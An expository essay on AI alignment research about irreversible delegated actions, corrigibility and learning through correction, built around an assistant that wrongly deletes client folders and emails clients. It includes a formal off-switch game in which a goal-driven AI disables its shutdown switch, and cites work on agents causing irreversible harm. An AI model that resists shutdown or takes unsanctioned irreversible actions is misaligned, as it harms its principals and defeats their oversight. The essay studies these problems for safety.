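# Irreversible actions and the limits of learning what someone wants through correction

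## How an assistant learns what someone wants from being corrected

An AI assistant is software, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by using tools to do things like open files, send messages, make purchases and delete data. The person or group it acts for is its principal. Any step it takes on the principal's behalf is a delegated action, whether or not the principal asked for that particular step. Assistants sometimes misread what their principals want. The common answer is that the principal can correct them, which both repairs the error and makes the next one less likely. This is less reassuring when the assistant's action is hard to undo. A principal can fix a wrong calendar date in seconds but may never recover a deleted archive.

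Suppose Ana, who runs a small firm, asks her assistant to clear out the old client folders and tell clients about a change of terms. The assistant has access to the firm's shared drive and her email account. It finds 140 folders that nobody has opened for two years and starts deleting them. It also emails a notice to every address on the client list. Both steps are reasonable readings of what she said. But by "old" Ana meant clients who have left the firm, and some of the folders belong to people who come back every few years. She had also meant to phone her largest client, with whom she is still negotiating, before anything arrived in writing.

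The assistant has made two value-inference errors, which are mistaken beliefs about what its principal wants or would mind. If it had wrongly believed that the drive keeps a copy of every deleted file, that would have been a mistake about the world, and the assistant might still have understood exactly what Ana wanted.

Ana could have said more, but not everything, because she would have had to foresee what the assistant would come across, and people leave out most of what they expect a listener to fill in. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents, the usual research term for assistants that act through tools, meet such unstated requirements. In an example close to Ana's, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean active projects or files without a backup. Across 205 simulated scenarios, the best of 16 models met all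 the unstated requirements 48.3% of the time. On the 56 scenarios about irreversible damage, the best score was 50%. These scores overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the test included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and the agents could not ask the user questions. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, later rewrote each of 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. With everything spelled out, agents finished 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. When the researchers removed the constraints from the request, agents still finished 77.5% of runs but kept to the constraints in only 4.7%, and no run did both. Part of that drop comes from the design, because an agent failed for breaking a rule that nobody had told it. Still, the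 agents respected nearly every limit they were told about. When the goal was missing, completion fell to 13.8%, partly because some agents stopped to ask. A limit that someone never thought to mention, like Ana's, is therefore the omission least likely to show up as an unfinished job.

Such errors can also come from an assistant's memory. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion about buying audiobooks, and the user asked when their passport expired instead of accepting it. The memory software recorded the suggestion as the user's own preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test acted on that record without checking.

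### Trying to do what Ana wants

The assistant may still have been trying to do what Ana wanted. Paul Christiano's essay *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the starting point for much later writing on AI safety, defines an AI system as aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano later called this property intent alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The essay gives the example of an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is. Alignment in this sense describes the assistant's motive, so knowing H better would make it more useful but no more aligned.

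An aligned assistant decides whether to ask H about apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is of what H wants, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge these too, and stay silent when it should have asked.

The alternative is to give the system the right values outright. Ana's assistant would need a full account, in advance, of what she cares about in dealing with clients, accurate enough to settle cases she has never considered. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, object that such values are often tacit, depend on context and change over time. Intent alignment requires less at the start because it leaves the assistant to find out what Ana wants.

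Intent alignment also guarantees less, since an intent-aligned assistant can wipe out a client archive in good faith. Christiano leaves such errors outside his definition because he thinks they are much less urgent than bad motives and will probably need different techniques. He also concedes that "trying" is hard to define for a machine. We can't simply equate a system's motive with whatever its training optimised, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, and it would be wrong to say that fitness is what motivates people.

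### The case for relying on correction

If an assistant with good motives can still make mistakes, the principal is the natural one to correct them. This works only if the assistant is corrigible, meaning disposed to accept and support attempts to correct it, which it won't automatically be. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows why with a small game adapted from earlier work. An AI system gains *U* if it completes its action and nothing if a human stops it. It can disable the off-switch, but doing so reduces its gain by *c*, which is smaller than *U*. If the human is going to object, leaving the switch alone yields 0 and disabling it yields *U* − *c*, so a system that cares only about its goal disables the switch. If the human objects only with probability *p*, leaving the switch alone yields (1 − *p*)*U* on average, so the system does better by disabling it whenever *pU*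 is greater than *c*. An assistant whose fixed goal was to have the old folders gone would therefore have a reason to keep Ana away from the stop button, and a stronger one the more likely she was to object.

Hudson therefore defines a corrigible goal as one that gives the system no incentive to avoid shutdown or a proper change of goal. He treats shutdown as a special case of goal change, in which the new goal is to stop at once. Principals need the system to have a corrigible goal even when nobody has been careless, because their preferences also change after they give an instruction.

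*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) argues that an assistant can be disposed to accept correction without a mechanism built specifically for that purpose. It starts with a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which include staying in charge. When the overseer presses the off button, the system switches off because that is what the overseer prefers.

He argues that an assistant needs to know very little about its overseer to be correctable. A very rough model of a person is enough to predict that she wants the machine to stop when she presses "off" and does not want it to lie to her. Ana's assistant can be badly wrong about dormant clients and still get this right. Learning enough to be correctable is much easier than learning enough to need no correction, and he expects these predictions to improve as systems become more capable.

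An assistant with a distorted picture of Ana's preferences still knows that she would want the picture to improve. So it helps her improve it, and the improved assistant has the same reason to help again. Christiano concludes that corrigibility "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", meaning that an assistant that starts close enough to what its principal wants will end up closer. He compares such systems to walkers on the floor of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, and contrasts them with someone on a balance beam. The balance beam represents a system that holds its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and defers only because deferring serves those values, so the system and the overseer become adversaries if the copy is slightly off.

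His main subject is AI systems that help design their successors, where far more is at stake than one firm's records, but the reasoning also applies to an assistant and its employer. He calls the essay rambling and its argument "not at all formal". He grants that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible, that corrigibility acquired through training can fail wherever training fails, and that some kinds of mistake clearly lead to disaster.

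Two replies challenge this convergence. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, from 2022, points out that the principal also has to be heading in a good direction. People like advisers who confirm what they already believe, and they make innocent mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so a perfectly correctable assistant may faithfully absorb bad corrections. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, from December 2025, compares the process to testing a cargo ship on a lake. The builders can fix leaks until the ship passes every test the lake allows, and still know little about how it will fare in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Similarly, a principal can correct only the faults they see, so correction stops once no visible faults remain.

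The second objection applies most strongly to systems that will change a great deal or end up in very different surroundings. An office assistant that does similar work every week stays fairly close to the conditions in which it was corrected. But Ana can still correct only the mistakes she notices. If the notice about terms had gone to a former client who quietly told a competitor, she might never have learned about the mistake.

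Even if she notices each error and corrects it well, the argument still requires that she can fix the results, and some of its supporters add a safeguard for when she can't. Potham and Harms want an assistant whose single overriding aim is to keep its principal able to guide and correct it, and they would have it "beep" for advice before an irreversible or ambiguous decision. They give the example of a refrigerator left open. If the assistant closes the door and the principal wanted it open, the principal can reopen it. If the assistant leaves it open and that was an oversight, the food spoils, and correction can't undo that. So the assistant closes the door and reports that it has done so. Their paper is a research proposal without experiments, so whether trained systems would reliably reason this way remains an open question.

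### Stopping, repairing and teaching

"Correction" can mean stopping an action under way, repairing what it did, or teaching the assistant what someone wants. These tend to happen together, but each depends on different conditions. Say Ana looks at the drive when the assistant has deleted forty of the 140 folders. She tells it to stop, and it does. She has it restore the forty folders from the drive's recycle bin. Then she explains that "old" means the client has left the firm, so that next year's clear-out goes better.

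Ana can stop the assistant only if it obeys her and she speaks up before it finishes acting. Corrigibility ensures that it obeys, but she may still not look at the screen in time, since sending an email takes about a second.

An assistant's ability to repair a mistake depends on whether the recycle bin was switched on, whether a backup exists, and whether the client has already read the message. The assistant's attitude hardly matters, because even a willing assistant cannot restore a folder if no copy survives.

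The basin argument depends on correction teaching an assistant what someone wants, and researchers have begun to measure how well it does. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that users had given to coding agents in real sessions, then tested six models on 19 later tasks where the same preferences applied. Without any record of the corrections, agents satisfied 31.6% of the preferences. A memory store that looked up past corrections raised this to 42.5%, and showing the agent every rule directly raised it to 55.0%. The figure reached 70.1% only when the researchers turned the rules into explicit checks on the agent's work. In some failures, the agent repeated the rule in its plan and then did not follow it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) found a similar gap for preferences in general. The best systems acted appropriately on at most two-thirds of the preferences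 they had remembered.

Part of the difficulty is knowing where a correction applies. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) corrected an agent on its work about one company and tested it on another. Compliance was 55% with plain retrieval of past sessions and 95% with a system that rewrote corrections as rules and supplied them at the relevant step. Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed both the system and the test, and every scenario began with an empty memory, so we can infer little from the higher figure about an assistant with years of partly contradictory instructions. The result does suggest that better engineering can make assistants less forgetful. Correction reduces errors, but more slowly and unevenly than the picture of a ball rolling downhill implies.

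All of this assumes that Ana got her folders back. Suppose instead that the drive keeps no deleted files, and that her largest client has already read the notice and called a rival firm. It is too late for her to stop anything. The assistant can apologise and learn, but its lessons are about folders that no longer exist and a client who may not return. Formal work on learning with unrecoverable mistakes examines how useful such lessons are. Which of the three jobs can a correction still do once nobody can undo the action? If it can only teach, is that enough to make the error tolerable?

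## Why learning from mistakes requires surviving them

If Ana's drive doesn't keep deleted files, her correction can't bring back the forty folders already deleted, but it can still save the ones the assistant hasn't reached and help the assistant do better next year. A correction made after the client has read the email can only help the assistant avoid similar mistakes later.

This suggests a short argument against relying on correction alone:

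1. The assistant will sometimes be wrong about what its principal wants.
2. Some of those errors will lead it to take irreversible actions, which are roughly those whose effects nobody can undo in time.
3. A correction that comes after an irreversible action can teach the assistant but can't repair the loss.
4. So the principal's ability to correct the assistant doesn't make all of its errors tolerable.

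Assistants will sometimes be wrong about what someone wants. Newer models may make fewer such errors than the ones Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested, but the argument depends only on some errors remaining, and some will as long as people leave things out of their instructions.

It is less certain that these errors will extend to irreversible actions. They won't if the assistant can't do anything permanent, for instance because every deletion goes to a recycle bin and every email waits an hour in the outbox. They also won't if assistants take enough extra care whenever the damage would be permanent. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found little sign of such care, since the best score on their scenarios about irreversible damage was 50%, against 48.3% overall. But they kept only scenarios that a leading model had already failed, so the comparison is weak evidence about everyday work.

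Correction can't, by definition, repair an irreversible loss. It also may not teach the assistant anything useful, because Ana may never find out about the loss, or the lesson may concern something that won't come up again.

Many irreversible errors don't matter. Someone who sends a birthday greeting with a spelling mistake may be unable to unsend it, but the mistake does little harm. People also accept a small risk of permanent loss every time they drive to work. So the argument shows only that if an irreversible error is tolerable, the reason must be something other than the principal's ability to correct it. Perhaps the error is small, or rare, or has to be accepted to get something worth having.

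### Few mistakes and small risks

One defence of relying on correction is that the assistant will make only a few mistakes before it has learned enough. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well learners can do, offers some support. Suppose that four yes-or-no questions settle all the assistant needs to know about Ana's wishes, such as whether "old" covers clients who may return and whether she phones people before writing to them. That makes 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses, and we assume that one of them is right. Under a standard method called the halving algorithm, the assistant always does whatever would be right on most of the remaining hypotheses. When it gets a decision wrong and Ana tells it so, it discards every hypothesis on which that action would have been right. These made up at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so 16 shrink to at most 8, then 4, 2 and 1. The assistant can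 therefore make at most four mistakes, however many decisions it takes.

Ana can live with four mistakes if each has a limited cost. If none can cost her more than £200, the four together can't cost her more than £800. But the algorithm counts mistakes regardless of how bad they are. If deleting the archive would be right on nine of the 16 hypotheses, the assistant deletes it, even if on the other seven Ana would desperately want to keep it. If the deletion turned out to be wrong, the guarantee would still hold, because the assistant would have made one mistake and eliminated nine hypotheses.

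Even if irreversible mistakes are rare, an assistant that makes enough decisions will probably make one. Suppose each decision carries an independent 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An assistant that makes twenty decisions a day reaches 1,000 in fifty days. To keep the chance below 1% over those 1,000 decisions, the risk per decision would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

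These figures are illustrative, and real decisions are not independent. An assistant's mistakes often come from a single misunderstanding, so they tend to cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes it more likely that Ana suffers no mistakes at all, but if she does suffer any, she can expect more of them.

The risk of each decision should also fall as corrections come in. If it halves after every 100 decisions, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake in 1,000 decisions drops from 63% to about 18%. But about half of the remaining risk comes in the first 100 decisions, when the assistant has learned little about Ana and she may already have given it access to everything.

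### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study this problem formally in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They describe the learner's task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over time. At each step the world is in some state, the learner picks an action, and the two together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores each action in each state. For Ana's assistant, the state would include which folders exist and what each client has heard, and the reward would measure how well things are going for her. The model allows actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a folder, after which no later state includes that folder.

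They measure success by regret, which is a human mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when each starts from the same state and acts for *T* steps. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than *T*, because its average shortfall per step then shrinks towards zero.

Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues show why with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The learner starts in a state with two possible actions. One leads to Heaven, where it gets a high reward at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it gets a low one. The learner can't leave either place, and it has no way to tell beforehand which action leads where. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the mentor chooses Heaven while the learner chooses Hell, the learner's regret is *T* − 1. After one try the learner knows which action it should have taken, but it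 can't go back and take it.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with two environments. In one, action *a* gives a reward every round and action *b* leads to a trap with no further rewards. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Any algorithm does badly in at least one of these environments.

Most guarantees about learning by trial and error avoid this problem by assuming that mistakes aren't final. Some theorists assume that the learner periodically returns to the start, as a program does when it begins a new game of chess. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach judges the learner only on how well it does from the state it has reached. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so a learner there is doing as well as possible. By that standard, an assistant that wiped Ana's drive and then managed the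 empty drive perfectly would count as a success.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed how badly that standard can mislead. They considered agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally, in this relative sense, in any environment a computer could describe. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an action it has neglected might turn out to be better. So any event that stays within its reach eventually happens. With probability 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that found those could stop exploring.

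An office assistant doesn't explore like this. It has already learned a great deal from human writing, and it doesn't delete folders at random to see what happens. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that Ana's assistant will wipe her drive. But it does mean that if we prove a method learns well by assuming every mistake is recoverable, we can't rely on that proof where some mistakes are permanent.

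### Asking instead of trying

A learner that can't safely try both actions could ask someone who knows which one to take. In the model that Plaut and colleagues use, the learner can query a mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. The learner never sees its rewards, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

Asking the mentor at every step would be safe but pointless, so the learner also has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the learner is in state *s* and does what the mentor showed it to do in state *s*′, its chance of avoiding disaster differs by at most *L* × ‖*s* − *s*′‖ from what it would be if it followed the mentor's advice for *s*. Here ‖*s* − *s*′‖ is the distance between the states and *L* is a constant.

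At each step, the learner predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for an earlier state, within a set distance ε of the current one, in which it asked the mentor and the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor shows it. It also occasionally asks at random, even in familiar states, to improve its predictions.

Learning from the mentor's answers limits the number of mistakes, much as the halving algorithm does. Asking in unfamiliar states also limits the harm from each mistake, which halving did not do. The limit is about *L*ε, because the learner acts alone only where the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby state. Plaut and colleagues prove that both regret and the number of queries then grow more slowly than *T*. The learner therefore approaches the mentor's performance while asking on a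 shrinking share of steps, even though some errors are permanent and nobody resets the learner.

The proof splits regret into two parts: the loss from having ended up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would choose in the learner's actual states. Judging a learner only from its current state leaves out the first part, which for Ana would be months of running the firm without an archive.

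The guarantee has limited practical use. Regret and queries grow roughly as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, the power is 3/4, and over a million decisions the algorithm's random queries alone come to about 32,000, or 3% of decisions. With ten dimensions, they come to about 534,000, more than half. Describing what goes on in Ana's office would surely take more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that a learner could need far fewer queries if it started with a body of examples, as a trained assistant does in a loose sense.

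Kosoy's earlier algorithm is a simpler example of the tradeoff between asking questions and making mistakes. It keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and a human advisor. It acts on its own only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide and learns from what the advisor does.

In a simplified version for Ana's 16 hypotheses, the assistant asks her what to do whenever the remaining hypotheses imply different actions. If one of them is right and she answers accurately, the assistant makes no mistakes. Each answer rules out at least one hypothesis, so it asks at most 15 questions, or at most four if each decision depends on only one of the four things it needs to know. The halving algorithm would have asked her nothing and made up to four mistakes, any of which might have caused her to lose the archive.

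*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also describes a cautious agent, but uses a different method. From an infinite range of possible models of the world, the agent takes the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result among them. When a mentor seems likely to do clearly better than that, the agent lets the mentor decide. Over time it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, although Plaut and colleagues point out that this result, too, measures performance only from whatever situation the agent has ended up in.

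Cohen and Hutter's safety result covers permanent harm more directly. For a very broad class of events, designers can make it as likely as they wish that the agent never causes an event that has not happened before, even if they can't define the event precisely. If nobody had ever wiped the only copy of a client's records, the agent would probably not be the first to do so. The guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has wiped such records. Another major drawback is that computing what such an agent should do is infeasible in general.

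### What the guarantees depend on

Having a mentor and encountering similar situations are not enough by themselves to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier companion to the Heaven or Hell paper, that in general an algorithm must either query the mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the mentor would always avoid catastrophe.

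The proof divides all possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the assistant can't infer which is safe from the answer for another section. Suppose an assistant makes a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess in those. If *L* is 1, each wrong guess carries at most a one in 20,000 chance of catastrophe. But the assistant makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of getting through all of them is below one in 10,000. Small risks accumulate as before, but here the assistant can't learn enough to avoid them.

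The positive results therefore also require that the mentor's way of deciding be learnable. Roughly, a limited number of answers must reveal enough of the pattern to predict the rest. The 16 hypotheses about Ana easily meet this condition, but an endless series of unrelated exceptions doesn't. When the condition holds, the 2024 paper shows that the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, falls towards zero as the time horizon grows. A falling average would not be enough, because a risk that shrinks at each step can still add up to a large total. Real preferences probably lie somewhere between a learnable pattern and a series of unrelated exceptions. Ana follows rules about her clients that an assistant could learn, but she also makes exceptions for a few people, for reasons only she knows.

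The learner also has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. The 2025 algorithm relies on perfectly accurate distances between states, and the paper likens this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the danger jumps at 3 mm, a learner that compares them only by size will wrongly treat them as alike.

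Ana's folders could mislead an assistant in the same way. A folder for a client who has left may match one for a client who returns every few years in age, size and file type. Ana can tell them apart because she knows the clients, but the assistant may find the case familiar and never ask. A later section discusses whether it could at least recognise that the deletion is permanent.

Regret also depends on the mentor's own errors. It measures how much worse the learner does than the mentor, so if Ana would have deleted the same folders herself, an assistant that deletes them has no regret. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually. According to the paper, high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and if no such person is available, it may be better not to use the system at all.

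The mentor in these theorems also shows the learner what to do, rather than only approving its plans. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who only watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one they would never carry out themselves. Ana would probably stop at a name she knew if she were clearing the drive herself, but she may click "yes" without reading if the assistant gives her a list of 140 folders to approve. So a theorem about asking a mentor what to do doesn't show that a confirmation button is safe.

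### Losses that remove the corrector

Ana can still correct the assistant after she loses her archive, so it can learn from its mistake. But a mistake can also remove the person who would correct it. If an assistant that manages a patient's medication misreads what she wants and she dies as a result, it can't learn from her what it got wrong.

A mistake can prevent correction even when the person who would correct it survives. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to close unused accounts, and it closes the only one from which anyone can change its instructions. The assistant may have been trying to do what she wanted, and it may accept every correction that reaches it, but none can reach it until someone restores the account.

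In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) calls a risk endurable if those affected could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would destroy them or cripple them irreversibly. For one person, a terminal outcome might be death, permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison. The loss of Ana's archive is irreparable, but she can endure it, and her firm probably can too. People can still learn from an irreparable loss if someone who understands the mistake survives it.

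Whether a loss is terminal also depends on whom we are considering. Bostrom notes that a world war could be endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the people and groups caught up in it. When a patient dies, her doctors and family can still investigate and change how the assistant works. If Ana's firm collapses, other firms can learn from it.

People usually deal with a danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argues that this can't work for existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," he writes, so we have to anticipate the danger and be willing to pay for prevention. He also thinks our habits are a poor guide, because we formed them by trial and error with dangers like car accidents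 and epidemics, which humanity as a whole survived.

People can sometimes learn about a disaster from a milder version of it. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help us estimate the chance of a large one, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Plaut and colleagues note that someone who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food, and that their model leaves out this kind of learning. Ana's assistant might learn about backups by losing an unimportant draft. This helps only if the small loss comes first and the assistant sees what it has in common with the large one.

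Christiano argues that correction gradually brings an assistant closer to what its principal wants. This works only if the principal is still there to correct the assistant after each mistake.

### Lessons for other people

If the company that makes Ana's assistant studies how she lost her archive and changes the software, it could still protect ten thousand other archives. In Bostrom's own examples, societies learned to manage epidemics and car accidents this way, by living through many of them. Across everyone affected, correction might prevent more loss than the original mistake caused.

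That is a good reason to report and study irreversible mistakes. But it doesn't make Ana's loss tolerable to her, because the lesson mostly benefits other people. Many principals may also suffer the same loss before anyone learns the lesson. If copies of one assistant together make a million decisions a day, a 0.1% risk of an irreversible mistake per decision means about 1,000 such mistakes on the first day.

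Some lessons also apply more widely than others. Checking for a backup before deleting anything is useful in every office, but knowing what Ana means by "old" is little help in working out what the owner of another firm means by it. An assistant can therefore learn general caution about permanent actions from other people's losses, but not much about what a new principal wants.

### Rough knowledge of what people want

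Another reply is that an assistant doesn't need to understand someone well to avoid the worst mistakes. It can know very little about Ana and still know that she doesn't want to die, go bankrupt or lose the only copy of a signed contract. This extends Christiano's claim that a rough model of a person is enough to make an assistant correctable. If the gravest errors are also the easiest to foresee, most of the errors left to correct should be ones the principal can survive.

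Kosoy gives some formal support for separating these two kinds of knowledge. In her theorem, the human advisor must avoid every trap without exception, but needs only a small probability of choosing the best action. The algorithm can still come close to the best possible performance because it learns which of the safe actions work well. Someone who reliably knows what would be disastrous, and only occasionally knows what would be best, can therefore be a good enough guide. However, the result concerns the advisor and doesn't show that an assistant could have such knowledge from the start.

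The reply works well for deaths and bankruptcies, which nearly everyone wants to avoid, but less well for a loss like Ana's largest client. Hardly anyone would call a notice about new terms dangerous, and with most clients it wouldn't have been. Seeing the risk required knowing about the negotiation and how this client would feel about getting the news in writing. Even a rule almost everyone would accept, such as never destroying the only copy of something important, requires the assistant to know whether another copy exists. The assistant can't learn that by understanding Ana better, because it depends on how someone set up the drive.

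## What makes an action reversible

The assistant gives the same command each time it deletes a folder, but whether the deletion is reversible depends on the drive. If the drive has a recycle bin, Ana can restore the folder in two clicks. If it has no bin but is copied every night, she loses at most a day's work on the folder. If it has neither, she can't get the folder back.

Researchers in automated planning, the part of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal, describe the world as a list of facts, such as "the folder is on the drive" or "the recycle bin is on". Each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand, and makes some facts true and others false. They call an action taken in a given state reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to that state. For example, when the recycle bin is on, deleting a folder moves it to the bin, and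 "restore" moves it back to the drive. When the bin is off, no available action brings the folder back.

A reverse plan is the sequence of actions that leads back to the original state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), which uses the standard planning language STRIPS, classifies actions by the states in which a single reverse plan works. An action is uniformly reversible over a set of states if the same plan undoes it from every state in the set. The strongest version covers all possible states. A weaker version covers only states that meet some condition φ, which could describe what is normal in a particular office. For example, if φ is "the recycle bin is on", "restore" undoes every deletion made while φ holds.

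A single plan can't always undo an action, because the way back may depend on the starting state. Suppose the assistant moves the 140 old folders into a single archive instead of deleting them. A folder that came from "Clients" has to return there, and one that came from "Tax 2023" has to return to "Tax 2023". *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore allows a different way back for each starting state. It also covers actions whose results are uncertain. An action is weakly reversible if, whatever its result, there is a way back that might work, and strongly reversible if the way back is sure to work. Recalling an email is only a weak way back, because the recipient may open it first.

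In the same scheme, an action is irreversible over a set of states only if it has no way back, even a weak one, from any of them. Deletion is therefore neither reversible nor irreversible across a mixture of drives with and without bins. Working out which label applies can be hard, even for a planner with all the facts. Deciding whether an action has a reasonably short reverse plan that works in every possible state is NP-complete. Roughly, this means a computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

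### A way back that Ana can use

Under the planning definition, an action is reversible if a way to undo it exists, even if nobody knows what it is. Suppose the assistant moves the folders into the archive without recording where each one came from. Every move is still reversible in this sense, because each folder can be moved back. But if each folder could have come from any of a dozen places, nobody may know where to return it. Similarly, anyone can retype an old price if they know what it was. So whoever reverses an action needs to know enough about the earlier state to restore it. Backups and version histories provide this information, and for the archive a list of where each folder came from would be enough.

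They also need the power to act on what they know. If the assistant transfers ownership of the drive to a former employee's account, the company that hosts the drive could transfer it back in a minute, but Ana can't. In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) argue that irreversibility is always relative to some party. A new law may be irreversible for a citizen living under it, but not for the government that passed it. They call a change locally irreversible if some group can't undo it but others could, and universally irreversible if all of humanity together couldn't. For a delegated action, the party that matters is usually the principal, along with anyone she can persuade or pay to help.

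Under their definition, a change is irreversible for a party if it meets three conditions. The party can expect the effects of the change to last a lifetime or longer. The party doesn't have, and can't acquire, the capacities and resources to undo those effects. And the change destroys something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or creates something the party has reason to think has no equivalent. The definition includes creation because people may be unable to get rid of something new, such as nuclear waste, just as they may be unable to recover something lost.

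Pols and Romijn chose a lifetime as the limit partly because of cases like the 99-year land leases that Tanzania's government granted to foreign investors. The leases may be reversible for the country, but they are not for the farmers who worked the land. For most office work, a lifetime is far too long a limit. If the assistant deletes the payroll file on Thursday and the backup service takes three days to return it, Ana recovers the whole file, but her staff don't get paid on Friday.

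The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has changed its definition of irreversibility, as Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) show in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* by setting out definitions from two of its glossaries. In the older glossary, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change did. In the newer one, recovery time is compared with "the time scale of interest" instead. Under the older definition, almost any deletion would be irreversible, since deleting a file takes a second and restoring it takes longer. The newer definition works better for Ana, but whoever applies it has to know that she needs the payroll file by Friday.

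Spending money can also reverse some actions that seemed irreversible. A specialist firm might rebuild a deleted file from the surface of a disk for £2,000, which Ana would pay for the only copy of a signed contract but not for last year's party invitation. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that there may be no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, only a range of costs. People can sometimes restore even a lost forest if they spend enough. In the economic sense he describes, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money the investor can't recover. If the assistant buys a laptop for £1,000 and Ana can resell it for £600, £400 of the purchase is irreversible. A definition of irreversibility needs some limit on cost, because with unlimited time and resources people could in principle undo almost anything.

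Finally, a restored folder is rarely identical to the old one. It may have a new date, and links that Ana sent to clients may no longer open it. Usually she wouldn't care, but if she needs the original date to show when she wrote a proposal, she has lost that evidence even though the full text is back. An action is therefore reversible if someone knows what to restore and can restore the earlier state in the respects that matter, in time and with acceptable effort and expense.

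### Sorting an assistant's actions

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply similar ideas to AI agents. They want users to be able to change instructions while an agent is still working, so they need to know which of its earlier actions the agent can undo.

They divide the agent's situation into two parts. Its epistemic state is what it has read and concluded so far, which the software can always roll back by cutting the agent's working text off at an earlier point. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of those changes can be undone. If Ana's assistant has misunderstood "old", the software can remove the misunderstanding, but doing so doesn't change the drive. What a client has learned from an email also belongs to the world state, because nobody can roll back the client's memory.

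The two parts can depend on each other. The assistant's working text may contain the only record of where it found each folder, so erasing the text first would make the folders harder to put back. Zhai and colleagues propose an algorithm that undoes actions in the world before it cuts the text, which is the safer order.

They then sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

| Class | Condition | Examples |
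|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the world | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | Nothing exactly undoes it, but a further action leaves the world acceptable under the new instructions | Sending an email and then a correction, booking a ticket and then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting unique data without a backup |

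Their definition of "irreversible" is narrower than the one used here. They classify a sent email as compensable, but it is irreversible by the definition above, because a correction doesn't make the reader forget the original.

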